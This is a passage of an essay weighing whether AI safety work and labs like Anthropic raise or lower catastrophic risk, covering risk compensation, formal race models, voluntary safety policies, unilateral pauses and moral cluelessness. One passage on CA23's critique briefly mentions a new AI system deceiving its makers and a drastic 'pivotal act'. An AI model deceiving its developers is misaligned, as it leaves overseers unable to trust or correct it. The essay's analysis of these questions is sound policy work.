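| 8 | 3 | 31% |
| 30 | 3 | 10% |

The first safety advances lead the lab to build something it would otherwise have left alone, which raises risk. Once the lab has nothing more to gain from taking greater risks, further advances reduce risk. Aircraft seem to have followed this path. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so hardly anyone would die in a crash. After flying became common, further safety work made each flight much safer, and passengers had little to gain from offsetting that with more reckless pilots.

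Safety work therefore increases overall risk only if the lab would rather not deploy than cause a catastrophe, and is holding back a great deal because of the danger. Heroin illustrates the second condition. It kills fewer people than alcohol, largely because fear of it keeps most people away. If someone made it exactly as safe as alcohol, it might well kill more.

The evidence from other fields is mixed. Studies of NASCAR, where a little extra speed can win a race, found a large compensation effect, but several follow-ups to Peltzman found little or none. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that drivers may take years to adjust, so a study of the period just after a safety measure is introduced would miss much of the effect. That is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

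A commenter on the essay doubted that AI labs were showing any meaningful restraint. If labs are already going as fast as they can, a safeguard can't speed them up, so it only lowers risk. The author mostly agreed about the labs of the time but thought there was a good chance they would show restraint as their systems became more dangerous. Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down shows why this matters. If labs did slow down out of caution, a better safeguard could give them a reason to speed up again.

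### Safeguards in a race

Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and several colleagues have studied how competition changes the effect of safety work on risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents one of their models, opens with a scenario in which safety researchers discover a cheap way to align most AI systems and teach it to every company, yet years later the deployed systems are as risky as before. In the model, each company faces a trade-off between safety and performance. The breakthrough would make a company's existing product safer, but it also lets the company build a riskier and more capable product to beat its rivals, and this competition can cancel the entire safety benefit.

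Safety improvements always reduce risk for companies at what the model calls the performance boundary, where any further gain in performance is prohibitively expensive. A safety breakthrough may therefore do the most good among companies that care little about safety, since they are already at the boundary. Among moderately careful companies, a small improvement may achieve nothing or encourage recklessness, and only a large one is sure to help.

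For total risk to rise, the model must also assume that the improvement works at every level of performance and that the winner of the race depends on performance according to one particular formula. Modeling Cooperation considers this combination highly unlikely in practice. These models therefore support the claim that competition wastes some of the benefit of safety research much better than they support the claim that such research backfires.

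*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two rival states. It finds that if the rivals are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, work to make those technologies safer will do less good than expected or will increase the danger. More hostile rivals are more likely to benefit from the safety work, because they would have taken the risk anyway. As with the single lab, whether safety work raises or lowers risk depends on how much the danger was holding the rivals back.

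Cheaper computing power can have a similar effect, which matters to anyone who would fund a careful lab. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, assumed that developers divide their computing power between safety and performance:

performance = B × (computing power spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power spent on safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Here A and B are constants, α and β describe how quickly spending pays off, and θ describes how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. "Safety" means the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster. If a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 2, that factor is about 0.71, so odds of 99 to 1 fall to about 70 to 1, and the chance of disaster rises from 1% to 1.4%. Among identical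 developers, cheaper computing power reduces safety whenever θ exceeds α/β.

Jensen and colleagues also considered subsidizing one developer. If that developer is much more safety-conscious than its competitors, meaning it believes safety is much more expensive to achieve, subsidizing it typically makes disaster less likely than subsidizing them would. If it is only somewhat more safety-conscious, the subsidy often makes disaster more likely. An investor who backs Anthropic because it is more careful than its rivals would have to know how much more careful it is, and couldn't learn that from the model.

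Other models leave out risk compensation and reach more favorable conclusions about safety work. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), safety research builds knowledge that scales down every later hazard, so earlier research protects more. If the computing power for it is diverted from customer use, every new capability still arrives on its original date. Unlike developers in the race models, those in this model never respond to greater safety by moving faster. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer with a limited willingness to give up usefulness for safety. If that willingness stays the same when a safety technique requires giving up less usefulness than before, the developer ends up with more safety. If it shrinks because the danger now seems smaller, some of the gain disappears.

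*Information in risky technology races* warns readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including its own. None of these models measures how real labs respond. Measuring this would require finding cases in which a lab deployed something because a new safeguard had made it acceptable, and estimating how dangerous the extra use was. RLHF may be one such case, if it made labs comfortable releasing models they would otherwise have held back.

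### The argument that safety makes failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, push the idea further. Imagine watching a rock climber who you are certain will fall. At four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. If you give it to her, she will climb higher and fall further, so you should refuse. Their argument against AI safety measures has the same structure and rests on four premises:

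1. A safety failure will certainly occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, we should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle that defenders of AI safety must answer by saying which premise they reject. They don't extend the argument to ordinary precautions such as sterilizing surgical instruments, which don't make the instruments more powerful.

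The first premise's claim of certainty is doubtful. If the chance of failure stays at 1% each year, the chance of at least one failure reaches 63% after a century and approaches 100% in the long run. But if the yearly chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of ever having a failure is only about 2%. Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to think that safety can't improve so quickly. Safety measures can only get so reliable because they depend on fallible people and institutions. Near-perfect safety also requires increasing precision, which causing damage does not. And even if safety and danger grow evenly matched, danger will sometimes get ahead by chance. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they are far from showing that failure is certain.

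*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes two ways the danger from AI might stop growing: a technical plateau, where scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, and a cultural plateau, where humanity bans the research. Either would limit how powerful AI can become, although an AI below the plateau could still kill 10,000 people.

The argument can still hold without certainty, but it then depends on how much a safety measure lowers the chance that AI ever fails and how much worse it makes the failure. The four premises don't specify either amount. If a measure halves the chance of failure and makes the failure three times as bad, expected harm rises by half. If it halves the chance but makes the failure only 50% worse, expected harm falls by a quarter.

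The focus on the first failure is a bigger weakness. A fall ends the climb, but an AI accident that killed 10,000 people would not necessarily end AI development. Suppose a safety measure would prevent such an accident, and the later chance of extinction is 10% with or without it. The measure saves 10,000 lives, even though it makes the first failure worse on average. But if the accident would frighten governments into precautions that cut the later risk from 10% to 9%, preventing it would cause about 80 million more deaths in expectation. Whether the measure saves lives overall depends on whether people would learn more from an early disaster than from any other warning, which none of the four premises covers.

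Cappelen and colleagues recognize the problem and give an example, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city. If you save the village, the first successful attack will be on the town, which is larger, yet you should obviously save the village if the other attacks will happen anyway. They reply that in the case of AI, we can't be sure that the later disaster will happen or that an earlier one wouldn't affect it, and they accept that the overall effect is complicated. They also think it unwise to be certain of an AI Armageddon, since a superintelligent system might ignore us.

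The third premise fails for some kinds of safety work. Someone replying to the paper on a forum pointed out that many people who warn about AI want to halt its development, and a halt would keep AI from becoming more powerful. Another reader observed that developers seem to be rushing ahead without any promising alignment methods. If they would build equally powerful AI without safety work, doing that work can't make an eventual failure worse. A measure that limits the damage may also be worth having even if it lets AI become more powerful. The philosophers grant this for handles fixed to the rock, which help the climber up but also let her slow her fall.

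### Voluntary policies and published risk reports

Several AI labs publish policies listing the dangerous capabilities that would lead them to add safeguards or hold back a model, and some publish reports on the risks their models pose. A policy can lower risk by committing the lab to precautions before commercial pressure builds, and by giving rivals and legislators a text to copy, as in Amodei's "race to the top". It can also raise risk by persuading governments that companies are already managing the problem. One of the forum participants who scored Anthropic so low feared this kind of reassurance.

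Suppose a lab's voluntary safety policy cuts the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, but legislators see the policy and drop a law that would have cut the probability by 0.3 points. The policy then raises risk by 0.2 points on net, even though the lab is sincere and keeps every commitment. If legislators would have passed no law without the policy, but use it as the basis for one that cuts risk by 0.3 points, the policy lowers risk by 0.4 points in total. Whether the policy raises or lowers risk therefore depends on whether it leads legislators to drop a law or pass one.

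There is less direct evidence on safety frameworks than on RLHF. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that some companies recently revised their safety frameworks when they crossed earlier risk thresholds or when regulations took effect. Revisions prompted by regulation suggest that law can shape voluntary policies as well as be shaped by them. Revisions prompted by a crossed threshold are harder to interpret. A company may have learned that the original threshold was wrong, or found the promised precaution too expensive. In the second case, anyone who relied on the old policy was reassured without getting the promised protection. *The MisAnthropic Statement* makes a similar charge about Anthropic's weakened pledges.

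Outsiders often can't tell these cases apart because, according to the same document, organizational safety audits are uncommon in the industry. The order of events doesn't establish cause either. If a rival adopts a policy a few months after Anthropic does, it may have copied Anthropic or anticipated the same law. To show false reassurance, a critic would need evidence that legislators were ready to act and held off because of a company's promises. Drafts, votes and correspondence might provide that evidence in a particular case, though legislators have many other reasons to delay.

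Published risk reports affect risk partly by changing what people believe. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* argued that if a safety project reduces risk slightly but people think it has reduced risk much more, someone should correct them, or the project could end up doing harm. A report that makes a model seem safer than it is encourages wider use and weaker rules, while one that reveals an unexpected danger has the opposite effect.

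An accurate report might also bring developers' estimates of the danger closer together. The commenter who doubted that labs show restraint thought this was one of the main benefits of technical safety work, because the developer most likely to go ahead is the one who least expects a disaster. But if an accurate report shows that a model is safer than everyone feared, developers may reasonably use it more, and total risk could still rise.

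## Joining the race, slowing down and dropping out

In the example ledger, channel C has the widest range, because rivals might copy a careful lab's precautions or rush to keep up with it. If the lab later drops out, they might take its exit seriously as a warning, or hire its staff and carry on. Founding the lab and closing it could both raise risk, because its entry may attract money and competitors that stay in the field after it has gone.

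### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a contest between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. It also chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

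score = capability − safety level

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner's AI runs.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. With an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1 it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. If the maximum capability, μ, is large, a team gains little from recklessness because differences in capability usually decide the race. If μ is small, recklessness can easily decide it.

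Armstrong and his coauthors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point where no team could do better by changing its own safety level while the others kept theirs. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. This can happen even if a company knows exactly how many chips and researchers it has, because it may not know how hard powerful AI is to build. All n teams then face the same choice, so they all pick the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

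Now let one team lower its safety level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because it turns a rival's success into its own, provided that the AI works. Against this gain, the team is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster if it wins, and it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

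ε × s × e / μ = ε / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would get if both were completely safe. But complete safety isn't stable, because if one team stayed completely safe, the other could raise its payoff from 0.50 to about 0.54 by relaxing its precautions a little. The first team would then have a reason to do the same.

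The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 1 under different assumptions about what the teams know.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

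The effect of information is more surprising. The race is safest when the teams know nothing, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but how safe it can afford to be depends on its lead over the runner-up:

winner's safety level = lead in capability / enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of only 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them. They recognized that keeping capabilities secret, which is often safer in the model, could make that trust harder to build.

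### When a careful entrant helps

Taken literally, the model counts against founding another lab. If a third team joins two others at full enmity, and no team knows its own capability or the others', the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. But the model assumes that all teams are alike and that each chooses whatever safety level serves it best, whereas Anthropic was founded on the premise that it is different.

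We can add to the model a team that always chooses complete safety, even if this makes it lose the race. The figures below again assume full enmity, μ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities.

| Who is racing | Safety level of each ordinary team | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary teams | 0.50 | 50% |
| Three ordinary teams | 0.33 | 67% |
| Two ordinary teams and an always-safe team | 0.48 | 50% |
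| The same, but the always-safe team has a head start of 1 | 0.27 | 29% |
| One ordinary team and an always-safe team | 0.82 | 12% |

An always-safe newcomer with no head start barely lowers the chance of disaster. Its precautions slow it so much that it wins only about 4% of the time, and the other teams respond to the extra competition by taking slightly fewer precautions, which cancels nearly all of the benefit. With a head start of 1, as large as the biggest possible gap in capability between the other two teams, it wins 60% of the time. The chance of disaster then falls to 29%, even though the other teams become much more reckless.

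The risk falls most if the careful team replaces an ordinary one. Whether Anthropic did this depends on what its staff and investors would have done without it, and here that makes the difference between a 50% and a 12% chance of disaster.

The most important assumption is that the careful team stays careful even when this could make it lose the race. If it gives in to pressure like everyone else, it is a third ordinary team, and its entry raises the chance of disaster by 17 percentage points. If it stays careful, how much it helps depends on how far ahead it is and which team it replaces. This supports Anthropic's case for being at the frontier, but on the awkward condition that a lab competes hard to get a head start and is then willing to lose it.

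Later models qualify these results. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's result on subsidies suggests that an entrant only slightly more careful than its rivals may not be careful enough. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, safety research does more good when rivals are more hostile, which complicates the advice about enmity. Hostility can therefore affect the value of a lab's research and the value of its diplomacy differently.

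In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a team can affect its rivals only by competing with them. It can't publish a method they adopt, lobby for a law that binds them, or embarrass them into behaving better. Anthropic's defense of its strategy relies on these other kinds of influence.

### The race to the top

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed nine things that he thought were hard to reconcile with Anthropic's stated purpose. Mowshowitz reproduced the list along with Dario Amodei's reply. Some items concern speed, such as an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research. Calvin also objected that the company had abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Another item was a draft bill the company had shared with Congress that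 would have overridden significant parts of state law.

Amodei replied that many of these things follow from the "race to the top", his strategy of raising the industry's standards by example. He said he had learned repeatedly that this works far better from the frontier. The reasoning is plausible, because when a small lab with a weak product adopts an expensive precaution, its rivals can blame the precaution for the weakness, which they can't easily do with a market leader.

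Amodei also listed things Anthropic had done in the past year that helped safety and cost it money. It had supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, when regulation was unpopular, and built strong safeguards against the use of its models to make biological weapons. It had also delayed the release of its Mythos model, supported controls on chip exports and refused to sell to companies based in China. Amodei thought these actions far outweighed Calvin's list.

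But a sacrifice by Anthropic is mainly evidence that the company is sincere. A precaution lowers risk through the race to the top only if it changes what another company does. The biological safeguards make Anthropic's own models harder to misuse, but an attacker can switch to a rival's model unless the rival adds similar safeguards. SB 53 is better evidence of an effect on rivals, because a law binds them whether or not they want to follow Anthropic's example, but Anthropic deserves credit only for the difference its support made. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role and argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed, but many others were involved.

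He dismissed the items about chips, computing power and AI research as ordinary business that predated his call for the industry to slow down. That may answer a charge of hypocrisy, but the items still count in an estimate of Anthropic's net effect on risk, because a frontier lab speeds up AI through its ordinary business. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill and some other matters better, and defended the weaker commitments as necessary for flexibility.

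*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but says that some competitors' safety practices would probably have been worse without Anthropic. It also grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. This is some of the better testimony for the race to the top, because a critic has no obvious reason to exaggerate either point.

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed by the end of the same day, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. They probably would not have responded so quickly to a company with no frontier model. But public agreement commits them to little. Days later, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin argued that the companies' competing incentives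 could make an actual slowdown unlikely.

### How the belief in leading can backfire

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team there, and quit in the summer of 2026, partly out of doubt that the company's existence made the world better off. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) argues that sincerity is part of the problem, and does not accuse anyone of lacking it. If you believe your company is more likely than its competitors to do good, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify each compromise on safety that helps it stay there.

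According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards recursively self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh thinks the company sped up the race significantly by advancing the frontier and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. It also helped Chinese developers, who could train their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's models (distillation).

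Zarkesh considers the damage to cooperation more worrying. Anthropic justifies being at the front largely by saying that it doesn't trust others to be there. The more charitably it views OpenAI, the weaker that justification becomes, so its staff have an incentive to keep thinking badly of their competitors. Zarkesh believes the resulting hostility towards rivals and China has held back agreements to slow down. In terms of the race model, Zarkesh is claiming that Anthropic raises enmity, which can matter as much as adding a team. With two teams that know nothing about capabilities, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 0% to 50%.

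Zarkesh was in a good position to see how people at Anthropic talked about their rivals and how reluctant they were to risk falling behind. That experience is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI, Google or the Chinese labs would have done without Anthropic, and the letter contains no estimate of how much sooner dangerous systems will arrive. Rivals may also have deserved some of the distrust. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with valuable safety research, work on regulation and several sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run, and ends the letter hopeful about what the company could do if it questioned its assumptions.

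A recent event provides a test of Zarkesh's claim about cooperation. OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text, which reveal how fast the models behind its products are improving. Frontier labs normally guard such figures, and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, but allows that OpenAI may expect to benefit if an agreement uses this measure. It would support the letter if Anthropic rejected every workable measure that might make it lose its position, whereas the fear that its beliefs prevent cooperation would look exaggerated if it accepted one.

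The race model may also be a bad guide to this kind of disclosure. In the model, teams are safest when they know nothing about each other. But real companies can agree to slow down, and they can hardly keep such an agreement if none of them can tell how fast the others are going.

CA23 objects to a different part of the strategy. CA23 infers from Anthropic's behavior that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for safety research. After that, Anthropic would use AI to build much more powerful AI and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single action drastic enough to secure the world against dangerous AI. Anthropic might describe its intentions differently. But any plan to race now and be careful later needs a lead, and CA23 expects Anthropic's to be less than a month when the time comes to pause.

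A month might be enough to fix a known fault, but it is probably too short to discover whether a new kind of system is deceiving its makers. Similarly, in the race model, when all competitors know one another's capability, a winner with a small lead chooses a low safety level. If CA23 is right about the size of the lead, much of the benefit meant to justify years of racing disappears, while the acceleration has already happened. The benefits from research, laws and example would remain, because they don't depend on a final pause.

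### Stopping alone

The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted developers to establish a way to pause if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage. But the company thought that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers continued.

The essayist Scott Alexander made the best-known version of this case in October 2026, in *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alexander's definition. According to Alexander, SURA's supporters believe that companies worried about AI must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. They also want worried employees to quit even if they do safety work at the better companies, and worried countries to restrict AI even if others carry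 on. Alexander adds that they have no plan for what happens if the race does continue.

Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. Many of the futures that turn out well would therefore have to come from Plan C, in which the more careful companies act without a global pause. They would build up a lead, agree on a pause among themselves when AI was about to become truly dangerous, and work on safety until the others had almost caught up. If all the careful people have quit by then, nobody will be left to carry out this plan. He also thinks SURA makes a global pause less likely.

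*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, gives a more economic version of the argument. It argues that precautions are expensive, and only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up, and with the field closer together, all of them would be more inclined to take risks. This matches the race model, in which a smaller lead means a less safe winner.

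In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Ethereum cofounder Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that every side can reason this way. Anyone who thinks they are the good side can conclude that they need to get ahead of the bad side, and if everyone acts on that, everyone races. One lab might really be safer than the others, so the objection doesn't prove the reasoning wrong for everyone. But a lab's belief that it is the responsible one is poor evidence that it is, since its rivals probably believe the same about themselves. They are also likely to respond to its lead by trying harder to catch up.

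Alexander replied that his first choice was a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If bargaining fails, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. He would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes this reply and offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are planning to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens raises its own militia to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. A government that stopped the cartels would be unlikely to reward the citizens' militia.

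The analogies differ in where the danger comes from. The second militia is a threat to Mexico whatever its intentions, whereas Ukraine's army is not a threat to humanity. A careful AI lab could be like either, depending on how safe its systems are. If its AI would cause a catastrophe 5% of the time and its rival's 50% of the time, letting the rival win would be terrible. If the figures were 45% and 50%, withdrawing would add little risk, and even a modest chance of persuading others to stop could make up for it.

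### A pause that can end

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander argued against too weak a version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a frontier lab stop its large training runs, and possibly its smaller capabilities research, on terms it defines itself. Its capabilities researchers would move to safety and product work instead of losing their jobs. If the pause did not lead others to pause, the lab would resume training.

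This answers part of Alexander's case, because the lab keeps its staff and revenue and has a plan for what to do if the race continues. Irving notes that Alexander admits, late in the essay, that he is arguing against a weaker version of the idea. Alexander's argument is strong against a lab that closes for good and leaves the race to reckless competitors. The real disagreement is about whether a pause that the lab can end has a good enough chance of making rivals pause to be worth the ground the lab might lose.

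In symbols, let p be the probability that rivals pause because the lab did. Let B be the amount by which a joint pause lowers risk, and L the amount by which lost ground raises risk if the rivals carry on. The pause lowers risk in expectation if:

p × B > (1 − p) × L

If rivals also stop, assume the lab's stopping lowers risk by 1 percentage point. If the lab leaves for good and this adds 1 point of risk when nobody follows, the chance that rivals follow has to be above 50% for leaving to reduce expected risk. If the lab resumes after two months and has lost only enough ground to add 0.1 points, a chance above about 9% is enough. These figures are invented, and a short joint pause might reduce risk less than a long one. If it lowered risk by only 0.2 points, the chance would have to be above about 33%. That is still below 50%, so someone could reject a permanent exit and support a trial pause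 without changing their opinion of the rivals.

CA23 estimates Anthropic's lead at less than a month. If that is right, Anthropic would fall behind during a two-month pause, which is a reason against pausing. But such a small lead would give it little time for safety work under Plan C, so by pausing it would give up less than Alexander's argument suggests.

Some people would prefer a safer-sounding deal in which each company promises to pause if the others do. Irving denies that companies would necessarily find this easier to accept than an outright pause, because they would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing and why, which companies don't usually do. This is a good point, but it also counts against Irving's own plan. A lab that has paused must decide whether its rivals have paused enough, and if it badly wants to resume, it will be tempted to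 decide that they haven't. Zarkesh's letter criticizes Anthropic for removing its earlier commitment to pause alone under certain conditions, and that removal suggests how easily such terms can change.

The same reasoning applies to countries, with a longer timescale. In *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), speaking for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls for AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland expects making the risk very small to take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so on this view no lead could replace an agreement. An opponent can answer that a pause now uses up part of the lead while AI is less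 dangerous, leaving less time for caution when it would matter more.

A real pause could provide evidence that analogies can't. Irving's view would gain support if a lab stopped training and a rival that had planned to continue then stopped too, especially if the rival's internal records showed that the first lab's pause had changed its plans. Alexander's view would gain support if rivals kept going or sped up, and the lab came back with fewer customers and less influence over the industry. Two companies pausing in the same month would prove little, since both might be reacting to the same accident or government pressure.

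Anthropic has taken one small step that rivals could copy. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 85. This step is also a poor test of Irving's proposal. Rivals would give up very little by copying it, so doing so would not show that they would follow a lab into a real pause. They might also ignore it only because they think 14 days is too short to matter.

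## Simple and complex cluelessness about long-run effects

If a lab pauses training for two months, its rivals may follow or speed up, and people can at least argue about which is more likely. The pause will also have effects nobody could predict. Engineers will go home at different hours, meet different people and have different children, and one of those children might grow up to build a dangerous AI system or to prevent one. Philosophers call this kind of ignorance about an action's overall effects "cluelessness".

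### Lenman's argument

James Lenman made the problem famous in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), an attack on consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Shiller quotes his main example in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. Around 100 BC, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit named Richard raids a village and kills everyone except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Richard's decision to spare her contributed to the harm Hitler did.

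The number of places in a family tree doubles with each generation back, so Hitler's has about 2^100 places for people of Angie's time. Far fewer people were alive then, so the same people must fill many of those places. Shiller concludes that most people of that era who had any descendants in the 20th century were ancestors of Hitler. Sparing almost any of them would have had the same result as sparing Angie.

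The argument, which Julia Markovits laid out in notes for an ethics course on MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), goes roughly as follows:

1. Actions that affect which people come to exist have enormous effects that nobody can foresee.
2. Many of the most important actions are of this kind, and a great many trivial actions help to cause them.
3. The foreseeable effects of all these actions are therefore a tiny part of their actual effects.
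4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. If consequentialism is true, we can therefore hardly ever tell whether we are acting rightly.
6. The Holocaust drastically changed which people came to exist, so on this view we can't tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting it.
7. We can tell that he did, so consequentialism is false.

The first three steps also apply to non-consequentialists who judge a lab by its effect on the probability of catastrophe. Some philosophers, including Shiller, resist these steps by arguing that the effects of most actions fade with time.

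### Why unforeseeable effects can cancel

The usual reply to Lenman, that unforeseeable effects cancel out because they are as likely to be good as bad, is wrong as a claim about what will actually happen. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), considers someone who helps an old lady across the road. Suppose this does 1 unit of good and also leads to 10,000 later effects, each independently and equally likely to be 1 unit of good or 1 unit of harm. The later effects will typically add up to about 80 units in one direction or the other, and the chance that they cancel exactly is only 0.8%. Helping the old lady therefore has only about a 50.4% chance of doing more good than harm overall.

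Each later effect has an expected value of zero, so the expected value of helping is still exactly 1 unit. Someone who wants to do what is best in expectation should help the old lady, even though helping is barely more likely than not to turn out well overall.

This reply assumes that the later effects are equally likely to be good or bad. Greaves defends the assumption by pairing possible stories. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is a matching story in which not helping her leads to one. Nothing makes one story more plausible than the other, so they should have the same probability.

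Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities if the evidence favors none of them. The rule can give contradictory probabilities. If you know only that a book's cover has a single color, the probability that it is red is 1/2 if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but 1/10 if you divide them into ten colors, including red.

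Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. If you know nothing about a coin except that it has two sides, you should surely think heads and tails equally likely. Doctors also rely on some form of the principle when they interpret medical trials, because the statistical analysis usually starts from a neutral assumption about which treatments work. Greaves admits that nobody knows exactly how to restrict the principle, but thinks it clearly applies to the old lady. This is convincing, because the matching stories differ only in which action comes first. Without any such principle, we couldn't criticize someone who was 90% sure, for no reason, that helping her would produce the dictator. Elinor Mason similarly argues in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) that we can't defend the principle independently but can't make practical decisions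 without it.

Lenman also thinks it is a mistake to treat an expected value of zero that comes from total ignorance like one that comes from knowing an act has no significant effects. An online essay that shares his title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, responds with the example of a magic box. Opening it will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one, and you have no idea which, so you have no reason to open it or leave it shut. You should still care enormously about the outcome and want to find out more. As with a fragile credence, the difference between the two kinds of zero matters only if there is a chance to investigate.

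### When the reasons don't match

Greaves calls the old lady's case simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, there are reasons to think that one option's unforeseeable effects will tend to be much better than the other's and reasons to think they will tend to be much worse, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators have ranked it highly, mostly because of the number of young children it saves. But saving children also changes the size of the population, because they live longer and may have children of their own, while lower child mortality may lead other parents to have fewer. If the world is badly overpopulated, the harm from a larger population could exceed the benefit to the children. Greaves doesn't endorse this claim, but thinks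 we can neither entirely dismiss it nor be confident that it is true. A separate worry is that when foreigners pay for health services, governments may provide fewer of their own and citizens may stop demanding them.

These reasons don't cancel, because they have no matching counterparts. Moving your hand to the left might disturb the air in a way that eventually causes a hurricane in Bangladesh, but keeping it still might do the same, so those two possibilities cancel. But the arguments that the world has too many people and the arguments that it has too few involve different facts, and someone has to judge how strong each argument is. Being unable to tell which side is stronger doesn't mean you should give each side a probability of one half.

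One response is to pick a probability anyway, using whatever judgment you have, and then maximize expected value. Greaves takes this seriously but also explores imprecise credences, which use a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

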